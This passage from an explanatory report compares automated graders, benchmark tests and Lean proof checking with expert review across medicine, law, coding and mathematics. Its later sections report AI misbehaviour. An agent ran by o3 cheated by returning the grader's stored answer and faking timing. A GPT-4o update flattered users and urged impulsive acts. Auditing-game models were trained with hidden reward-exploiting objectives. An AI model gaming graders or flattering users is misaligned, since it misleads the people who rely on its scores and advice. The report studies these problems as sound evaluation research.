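The model graders were reliable on guidance and informativeness. They also ranked the chatbots' empathy much as the experts did, but scored it far too high. The estimates for empathy are uncertain. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

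The low figures for safety result partly from the statistic used. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 conversations, then compared the averages. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while average informativeness scores ranged from 3.32 to 4.76. When chatbots are nearly equal, small grading errors can change their order.

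Suppose a grader's errors have a variance of 0.03 for both informativeness and safety. The variance between chatbots is about 0.23 for informativeness and 0.03 for safety. Consistency would then be roughly 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.03), or 0.88, for informativeness and 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.03), or 0.50, for safety. The grader would look much worse at judging safety even though its errors were the same size.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. The experts' scores for relevance had almost the same spread as those for understanding, another of the seven qualities, yet GPT-4o's consistency was 0.53 on relevance and 0.82 on understanding. The confidence intervals are wide enough that even this gap could be due to chance.

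Because the comparison uses averages, it also can't show whether a grader would catch one dangerous reply among a thousand good ones. High consistency on safety would have shown only that the grader could pick the safer chatbot.

Results from other areas of health care vary just as much with the task. In the studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, agreement between graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Graders agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 facts in summaries of hospital stays, but on only 73% of judgements in one study of counselling. A grader can check whether a fact about a hospital stay is in the patient's record.

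The earlier paper *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that experts and a model grader had the same overall preference only 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. These figures are weak evidence about current graders because the study used models that are now old.

### One grader failed in law and another did well

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the case from the 2025 exam for prospective members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik each wrote a judgment, and the official examiners gave them 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, respectively. The pass mark was 50.

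GPT-4o graded the same three judgments using the examiners' criteria and a correct legal analysis for reference, and gave them 88, 90 and 85. The examiners and GPT-4o scored language and style similarly for the two stronger models, so nearly all of the gap came from substance. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28.

The examiners found that Claude 4 Sonnet had cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 had used irrelevant case law and invented a legal problem that wasn't in the facts. Bielik had confused two legal questions and given hardly any reasoning. GPT-4o, the model grader, missed most of these flaws even though it had been given the correct analysis.

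Fluency initially misled the human examiners too. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments seemed legally sound until the examiners read more closely and found the problems. Their expertise helped only once they checked whether the cited provisions existed and supported the argument.

This is a very small test, with only three judgments and one grader. The AI models also took the exam separately from the human candidates, so the examiners probably knew they were marking AI answers and may have been harsher. But bias can't explain citations to articles that don't exist, and a gap of 51 to 77 points is too large to be explained by ordinary differences in strictness.

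In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about grading legal work. They collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 open questions in English and German. When they compared model graders with human legal experts using the alternative annotator test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all outperformed the human graders.

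Combinations of models also passed. For example, the lower of the scores from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the experts' consensus than individual experts' scores were. For their main results, Fan and colleagues used the lowest score from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.

Taking the lowest of several graders' scores is a simple remedy for leniency. Suppose three graders give an answer 80, 75 and 40 points, and the third has noticed an invented citation. The average is 65, which may still be a pass, while the lowest score is 40. But one unreasonably harsh grader can fail a good answer, so the method works best when most errors are too generous, as they were for most graders in CounselBench.

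GPT-4o appears in both legal studies, so the model alone can't explain the different results. How the grader was prepared probably mattered a lot. In *LEXAM*, two authors with doctoral-level legal training repeatedly revised the grading instructions using a varied sample of courses. They paid particular attention to how severely to penalise errors, and told the grader to mark down fabricated or incorrect citations. The professors' model answers also set out the expected reasoning. Karp and colleagues gave their grader criteria and a reference too, but they don't describe testing the grader against experts' marks before using it.

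The tasks also differed. An answer to a law school question can follow the professor's model answer fairly closely. A full judgment is longer and has to be coherent as a whole, and the grader must notice when a plausible paragraph has nothing to do with the case. *LEXAM* is good evidence that model graders can match legal experts at grading university exams, but it doesn't show that they could safely assess real judgments.

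Language may also have contributed, since models have generally been trained on less Polish than English or German. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested this more directly. They ran two models through safety tests in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and compared a model grader's verdicts with those of human annotators. The grader's reliability varied between languages. A grader that experts have checked only in English therefore needs another check before anyone relies on it in other languages.

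### Do the experts agree with each other?

All of these comparisons treat the experts' judgement as the standard, which is reasonable only if the experts broadly agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, in a study at Stanford. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing eight five-point scales and practising on examples, then used the scales to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages.

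The psychiatrists still disagreed badly. Across the eight scales, the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything under 0.40 counts as poor. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits.

One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

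If one psychiatrist gives a 2 and another gives a 4, the average is 3, a score neither thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages can train a model towards a standard that no clinician holds. Adding more experts would make the average more stable but wouldn't solve this problem. The correlation for all scales together was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. By the standard formula, the average of ten similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.79, which most researchers would call excellent, but the scores would still be compromises between differing judgments.

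A larger group of more than 100 psychiatrists, whom the researchers polled at a conference, was also divided. Their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

The study reports that the experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, though the differences between topics are modest. On average, ratings were 0.60 points from the group's mean both for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The disagreement about suicide and self-harm is still worrying because bad answers on those topics could do the most damage.

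The study's harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what a high score means. It says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treats high scores on the two scales for potential harm as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strict about boundaries gave average scores above 4.7 on these two scales, which by the first definition would mean they considered the answers almost harmless. The psychiatrists clearly disagreed about boundaries either way, but it is uncertain whether this one was the strictest of the three about safety as a whole.

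### Why CounselBench found high agreement

CounselBench seems to contradict the Stanford study. Its experts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83 on the five scales for which the researchers report it, while the Stanford psychiatrists had −0.20 to 0.21. Alpha is another measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative if raters disagree more than chance would predict. Both results can be right, for reasons related to the statistic, the task and the people.

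Like the intraclass correlation, alpha depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose the observed disagreement is 0.5 in two studies. If the answers in the first range from terrible to excellent, the disagreement expected by chance might be 2.5, which gives an alpha of 0.8. If nearly all the answers in the second are decent, the expected disagreement might be 0.6, which gives an alpha of about 0.17. CounselBench compared four answers to each question and averaged alpha over the questions. Its answers included some by therapists, which scored much lower than Llama 3.3's. The Stanford answers all came from AI models, which probably made them more alike.

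The tasks also differed, since judging which of several forum answers is most helpful is easier than judging how likely an answer is to harm a stranger in a crisis. The Stanford team wrote messages about serious symptoms and varied how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists often had to guess what the user would do next.

The Stanford team chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical approaches, which made disagreement easier to find. CounselBench used 100 American practitioners, only one of them a psychiatrist, with five rating each set of answers. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each of their views is in the profession, but they do show that qualified experts can hold them.

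The high agreement in CounselBench also doesn't cover medical advice, for which the researchers report no alpha. Other figures suggest considerable disagreement. Of the 451 sentences that at least one expert flagged as medical advice, two or more experts flagged only 61. This probably overstates the disagreement, since experts may have picked different sentences to illustrate the same problem. But ratings also differed by experience. On answers that all experience groups had rated, practitioners with one to three years of experience reported medical advice in 19% of ratings, and those with five to ten years in 2%.

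The CounselBench professionals largely agreed on which answers were good but agreed much less on which ones overstepped a professional boundary. The Stanford study found a similar pattern, which makes the graders' poor results on medical advice harder to interpret. The figures for sentences that two experts flagged are the most convincing, because they exclude objections that only one expert raised.

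### When is it really a miss?

A grader has missed a problem if it passes one that other experts would accept once someone pointed it out. If informed experts would still be divided, the grader's verdict matches one side's view, but both cases are counted as errors in agreement statistics.

The invented articles in the Polish exam were clear errors that the model grader missed, since anyone with access to the law can check whether an article exists. The least clear case is whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI every time it discusses mental health. The OCD answer falls between the two. Many clinicians would object to a therapist suggesting medication, while others would see a general remark about SSRIs as ordinary health information.

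Sometimes both kinds of objection apply to the same answer. In CounselBench, a woman with severe depression wrote that her husband wanted a divorce but kept changing his mind about whether to work on the marriage. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply was sympathetic and referred to his "ultimate decision to leave". One expert objected that the reply assumed the divorce was final, an error anyone can confirm by rereading the question. Another dismissed this sort of sympathy as a pity party and objected that the reply didn't address the woman's own part in the problems. Many therapists would strongly disagree with the second expert, so a grader that ignored that complaint wouldn't necessarily have missed anything.

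To separate the two, researchers could show each disputed passage to several new experts, along with the objection but not who made it. None of these studies did this for the problems their graders passed, so their results don't show what share of the apparent misses other experts would confirm.

Comparing a grader with the experts one at a time can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first figure makes the grader look reliable, but it includes many cases where the grader agreed with only a minority of the experts. Agreement with at least one expert also becomes more likely as the number of experts grows.

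For real disagreements, Jafari and colleagues recommend modelling each clinical approach separately and sending disputed cases to people. Written rules would settle some of these disputes for grading. A model could easily check whether an answer says it comes from an AI or refers the user to a professional. The developer would still have to decide which of the two to require, and the Stanford psychiatrists show that the developer could find a qualified expert to support either choice.

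## Can work pass its automated tests and still fail expert review?

Yes, work can pass its automated tests and still fail expert review. Open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. That estimate allows for how strictly they judged code written by people. The models that wrote the code date from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be quite different now. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a formal proof checker is more reliable than expert readers at deciding whether a proof is valid. Experts still need to decide whether the proof establishes the right claim.

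A software test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so confident wording can't mislead it the way it misled some of the model graders of clinical and legal answers. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check, and a developer who reads the code may notice other problems.

### Code that maintainers would not merge

An open-source project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. *Research Update* (2025), a very small study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared this kind of decision with automated tests. METR's staff gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They scored its code with tests that the projects' developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent never saw. The agent passed 38% of the time. The staff then read 15 of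 its submissions and found none that a project could merge without further work.

Only four of those 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other problems, such as code that would be hard to maintain. One had passed without correctly doing what the task asked. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's code was probably useful but unfinished.

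In several other runs, the agent found the developers' own solution online. Tests can't distinguish a copied solution from an original one, so the staff had to find and remove these runs by hand.

It is hard to tell how much of this result came from strict reviewing, because the reviewers did not maintain the two projects and did not judge any human-written code by the same standard.

METR (2026) fixed both problems in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The study included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests rejected good work.

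The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know which patches came from AI models, though they may have guessed or recognised some of the old ones.

METR used this figure to adjust the AI models' results. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. Before the adjustment, the models' average score was 34.9 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automated tests. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

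The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The study's figures imply that maintainers accepted about 38% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so the adjusted rate could be between 48% and 70%. That means maintainers would have rejected 30% to 52% of the passing patches after a fair allowance for their strictness. "Roughly half" is near the top of that range, but even at the low end, the tests passed a lot of code that maintainers didn't want.

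Fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap either. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. Even when the researchers counted every AI patch that reached 80% as a success, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

The AI models benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in all four passing submissions from 2025. But they were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as proof that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would have solved many of the problems.

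### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

The mix of reasons for failure changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

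These objections have different remedies. If a patch passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem, the tests were incomplete, and someone could write a better one once a maintainer has pointed out the fault. Projects already use programs to catch formatting errors, though the maintainers in this study had to work without them. It is harder to automate judgments about whether code is needlessly long or will be awkward to maintain. A model grader that knew the project's conventions might make some of these judgments, but neither study tried one.

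### Has the gap narrowed?

The study doesn't reliably show how the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores changes over time, even for the models it covered. Across all five models, test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap shrank over time.

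There is better evidence that the tests overstated how long a task the models could handle. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if the tests judged its work, but about 8 minutes if the maintainers did. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and current models are far more capable, so we can't assume the 24-point gap applies to them without a new review. A February update on a separate experiment (METR, 2026) offers indirect evidence of change. In the first half of 2025, experienced developers had taken about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The researchers began a new experiment that August, but many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which made the new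 speed measurements unreliable. Their refusals suggest that developers had come to find the tools more useful, but they could still need to correct much of the code.

### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject good work. When maintainers checked failed patches, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only 1 of 27 issues. That sample was small and not random. People had also already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would reject valid fixes, so it should make this error less often than most benchmarks.

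After examining faulty tasks in a coding benchmark, OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified still had similar ones. It explained that a developer who fixes a bug writes tests for that particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and the benchmark then applies those tests to every other solution. For example, if an issue asks for a clear error message when a file is missing, and the developer's test checks for the exact words "File not found", an agent that writes "No such file" meets the request but fails the test.

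People had checked these tasks once and missed such cases, so expert review of a benchmark does not guarantee that its tests are fair. OpenAI also observes that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect, and connects this with better models. When a strong model keeps failing one task, people have a reason to inspect that task, as happened with the rounding error in CORE-Bench.

### Office work that professionals compared blind

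Much professional work has no automated tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from 1,320 tasks of this kind in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task took an expert seven hours on average. The finished work consists of files such as reports, spreadsheets and slides.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled files from the AI models and a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the methods are now of more interest than the scores.

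According to the professionals' explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver a promised file or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting.

Some of GPT-5's faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers then instructed the model to convert its files to images and look at them before finishing. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already notice the squares, but it had inspected its files this way only 15% of the time before the new instructions, compared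 with 97% afterwards.

### An automated grader for professional work

Because expert comparisons are slow, OpenAI also trained a model to make them. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random between two files would agree half the time, so the five-point gap should be judged against the experts' 21-point margin over chance. If there were no ties and each side won equally often, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 among the experts and 0.32 between the model and the experts.

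The experts' 71% agreement rate is also less of a problem when several experts vote. Suppose that one file in each pair is better and that experts make mistakes independently. Two experts would agree 71% of the time if each picked the better file 82.4% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² is about 0.71. A grader that agreed with such experts 66% of the time would pick the better file about 75% of the time. A majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, and GDPval used three experts for each file. Taking the majority of three runs of the same automated grader would improve accuracy much less if it repeated its mistakes.

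Real experts share some preferences, so their votes would help less than this calculation implies. But the calculation still explains why a grader can agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other and yet be a poor replacement for a panel of them. Patwardhan and colleagues call their grader experimental, recommend human comparison instead, and don't give automated results for every task.

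Other researchers have since used GDPval with models instead of experts as graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, gives a model grader the task, the source files, a rubric, and two files without names. The researchers tried three small models as graders, and any two of them gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. This is slightly higher than the agreement between human experts in the original study, but it doesn't mean that the models judge the work better. For example, they could all overlook the same wrong figure in a music tour's profit and loss statement, which is one of the tasks. The paper also compares the graders with human reviewers, which is a more relevant test.

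### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code. When someone compiles the code, a core program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody needs to read the proof. The guarantee depends on the kernel having no serious bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one that developers had to fix in 2026.

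Expert readers have never been able to offer anything comparable for a very long proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians contributed to its proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean, 43.1 million lines long, after its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days.

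Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization exposed errors that experts had published. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but there were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues on the Axiom team proved it with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had therefore been right about the result for 40 years while relying on a faulty proof. A reader who knows that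 a theorem fits everything else in the field may pass quickly over a doubtful step, but Lean's kernel won't accept a proof with that step missing.

A person still has to run the check, which can be a lot of work. Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The mathematician wasn't willing to make any claim about the proof until after compiling it there.

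### Is it the right theorem?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement is what the author meant. Xena gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because it is meaningful, though Lean would reject any attempted proof.

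A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which provides Lean proofs for nine conjectures that a model solved, warns that a file can compile and still prove less than its author intended. A file can also assume a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, one can easily prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

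Readers can also assume that a Lean file proves more than anyone claimed. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. A person who knows Lean can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the statement alone, which is much quicker than reading the proof.

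Sometimes the statement is long too. The Lean statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the agents proved the theorem. If one group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. The proof gives less assurance against errors that weaken the theorem, such as a definition of "simple group" that excludes some simple groups.

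*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean version of a result from quantum computing theory. Agents and reviewers had to file a note whenever the formal version seemed to differ from the original paper, and they were not allowed to weaken a statement just to make it compile. They filed 25 notes in about six weeks. Three led to corrections of formal theorem statements, 13 led to repairs elsewhere in the formal version, and nine turned out to involve no discrepancy. The three statement corrections matter most here because Lean's kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

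### The outside review of the Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the pure form of the theory, without matter, exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and it supplied a formal proof in Lean. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the work before its release. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee says that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so that was not the hard part. The experts had to determine whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

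The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object it had built was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The construction had therefore been good enough from the start, but the original theorem didn't show it. Douglas and colleagues had earlier described their task as comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the written account.

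Here, experts found a weakness in a proof that had passed a mechanical check. Finding it required deep knowledge of what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, but not a line-by-line reading of the proof. The case doesn't show that only people could have found the weakness, since the committee did not report giving the same question to another AI model.

A Lean check also doesn't show that a written proof is correct if it differs from the formal one. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, meaning some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. An AI system can replace a faulty step with a sound one so that Lean accepts the code, leaving the written step faulty. The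 theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument can't rely on the Lean check.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. The proof concerns the general case, and human readers have no procedure that always works either, though an expert can at least ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means.

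Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority, and doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true before studying them. This is a weak objection to Lean's reliability, because most mathematicians already trust many theorems they have never checked. It is a better argument that verification differs from understanding, and that someone who hasn't understood a proof would find it hard to notice what is odd about its statement.

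### Who deserves credit for a proof

The Yang–Mills committee also found that the earlier work the construction rests on was not properly credited. A valid proof can fail expert review for this reason. Lean files record which statements a proof uses, but not where the ideas came from. An AI model could help search the literature for earlier versions of an argument, though people would still have to decide how much credit each contribution deserves.

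Neither experts nor proof checkers have the evidence to settle some questions of credit. Smithsonian Magazine reports a dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof involving the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the problem and putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and reports getting no answer to that question, but accuses no one of wrongdoing. OpenAI says its researchers and AI agents had no early access to the pair's work. Someone would have to examine OpenAI's training records to settle the question about training.

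## What have people noticed about a whole model that its test results did not show?

In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI felt that something was slightly wrong with a new version of GPT-4o that had done well in its tests. They were right, although they hadn't identified the problem. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Developers who want to know how a model behaved across thousands of runs now have AI systems do much of the reading, and a network alarm led a British government institute to discover serious misbehaviour in one of its own tests.

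In these open-ended reviews, nobody has said in advance what to look for, whereas a maintainer reviewing a patch at least knows what the patch is supposed to do.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring early usage and user feedback, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

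Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

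Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the new version, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

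The A/B tests with users were weaker evidence than they looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. The tests also used thumbs-up ratings as one of their measures. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers were judging something other than approval, which is probably why their impressions were useful.

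OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

The case shows that skilled people can notice a real problem that the tests miss. It doesn't show how often they are right, because OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates. If they also feel uneasy about 5% of the good ones, a warning means a 64% chance of a real problem. If they feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, the chance is only 18%. Delaying a release over a vague feeling is much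 easier to justify at 64% than at 18%, and a company could find out its own figure by keeping a record of its testers' warnings.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. This makes it possible to count what the investigators miss.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They taught a model about dozens of invented quirks in reward models, the automated graders used in training. They also trained it to do whatever would score well given those quirks, even when users wouldn't want it. One invented quirk was that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

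Four human teams investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. One team is too few to show how much the limited access mattered, but most outside testers have the same limited access.

Anthropic tried AI agents on the same model in July 2025. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for examining the model's internals succeeded in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

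If each investigation has a 13% chance of finding the correct answer, at least one of five independent investigations would find it about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵). But in a real audit nobody knows the answer in advance, so someone has to pick out the correct report from several plausible ones. Extra attempts therefore help less in an audit than in red teaming, where a successful attack is usually easier to confirm.

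AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. The researchers found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did little to help an agent that had to decide when to use them and interpret their output.

None of these exercises shows whether agents now match human teams under equal conditions. Human teams did better in 2025, but three successes out of three is a tiny sample, and the true success rate for such teams could plausibly be as low as 29%. The agents' results also come from models that are now old, and current agents would probably do much better. A fair comparison would give both sides the same access and hours. It would also need a new hidden flaw, since a current model may well have read about the chocolate.

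### Reading what an agent did

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find out whether an agent earned its score. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. When asked to make a program faster, the model found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that its program appeared very fast, and anyone who saw only the score would have had reason to think the engineering was excellent.

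An implausibly high score gives people a reason to read an agent's transcript, but they may never read the transcript of an agent that cheats and gets an ordinary score. Evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

AI models therefore do a growing share of the reading. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, concluded that it couldn't search every transcript for cheating by hand and built a system of AI reviewers to help. Transluce, a research organisation, made a tool called Docent that summarises large sets of transcripts. Docent can find corrupted tasks, faults in the test environment and unexpected behaviour by the agent, so it does some of the work that METR's human readers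 do.

People can fairly easily ask an AI reviewer about cheating because they already know many of its forms. It is harder to tell whether AI reviewers would notice something nobody had thought to ask about, and the best evidence comes from two sets of incidents in 2026.

### Who noticed the UK institute's incident?

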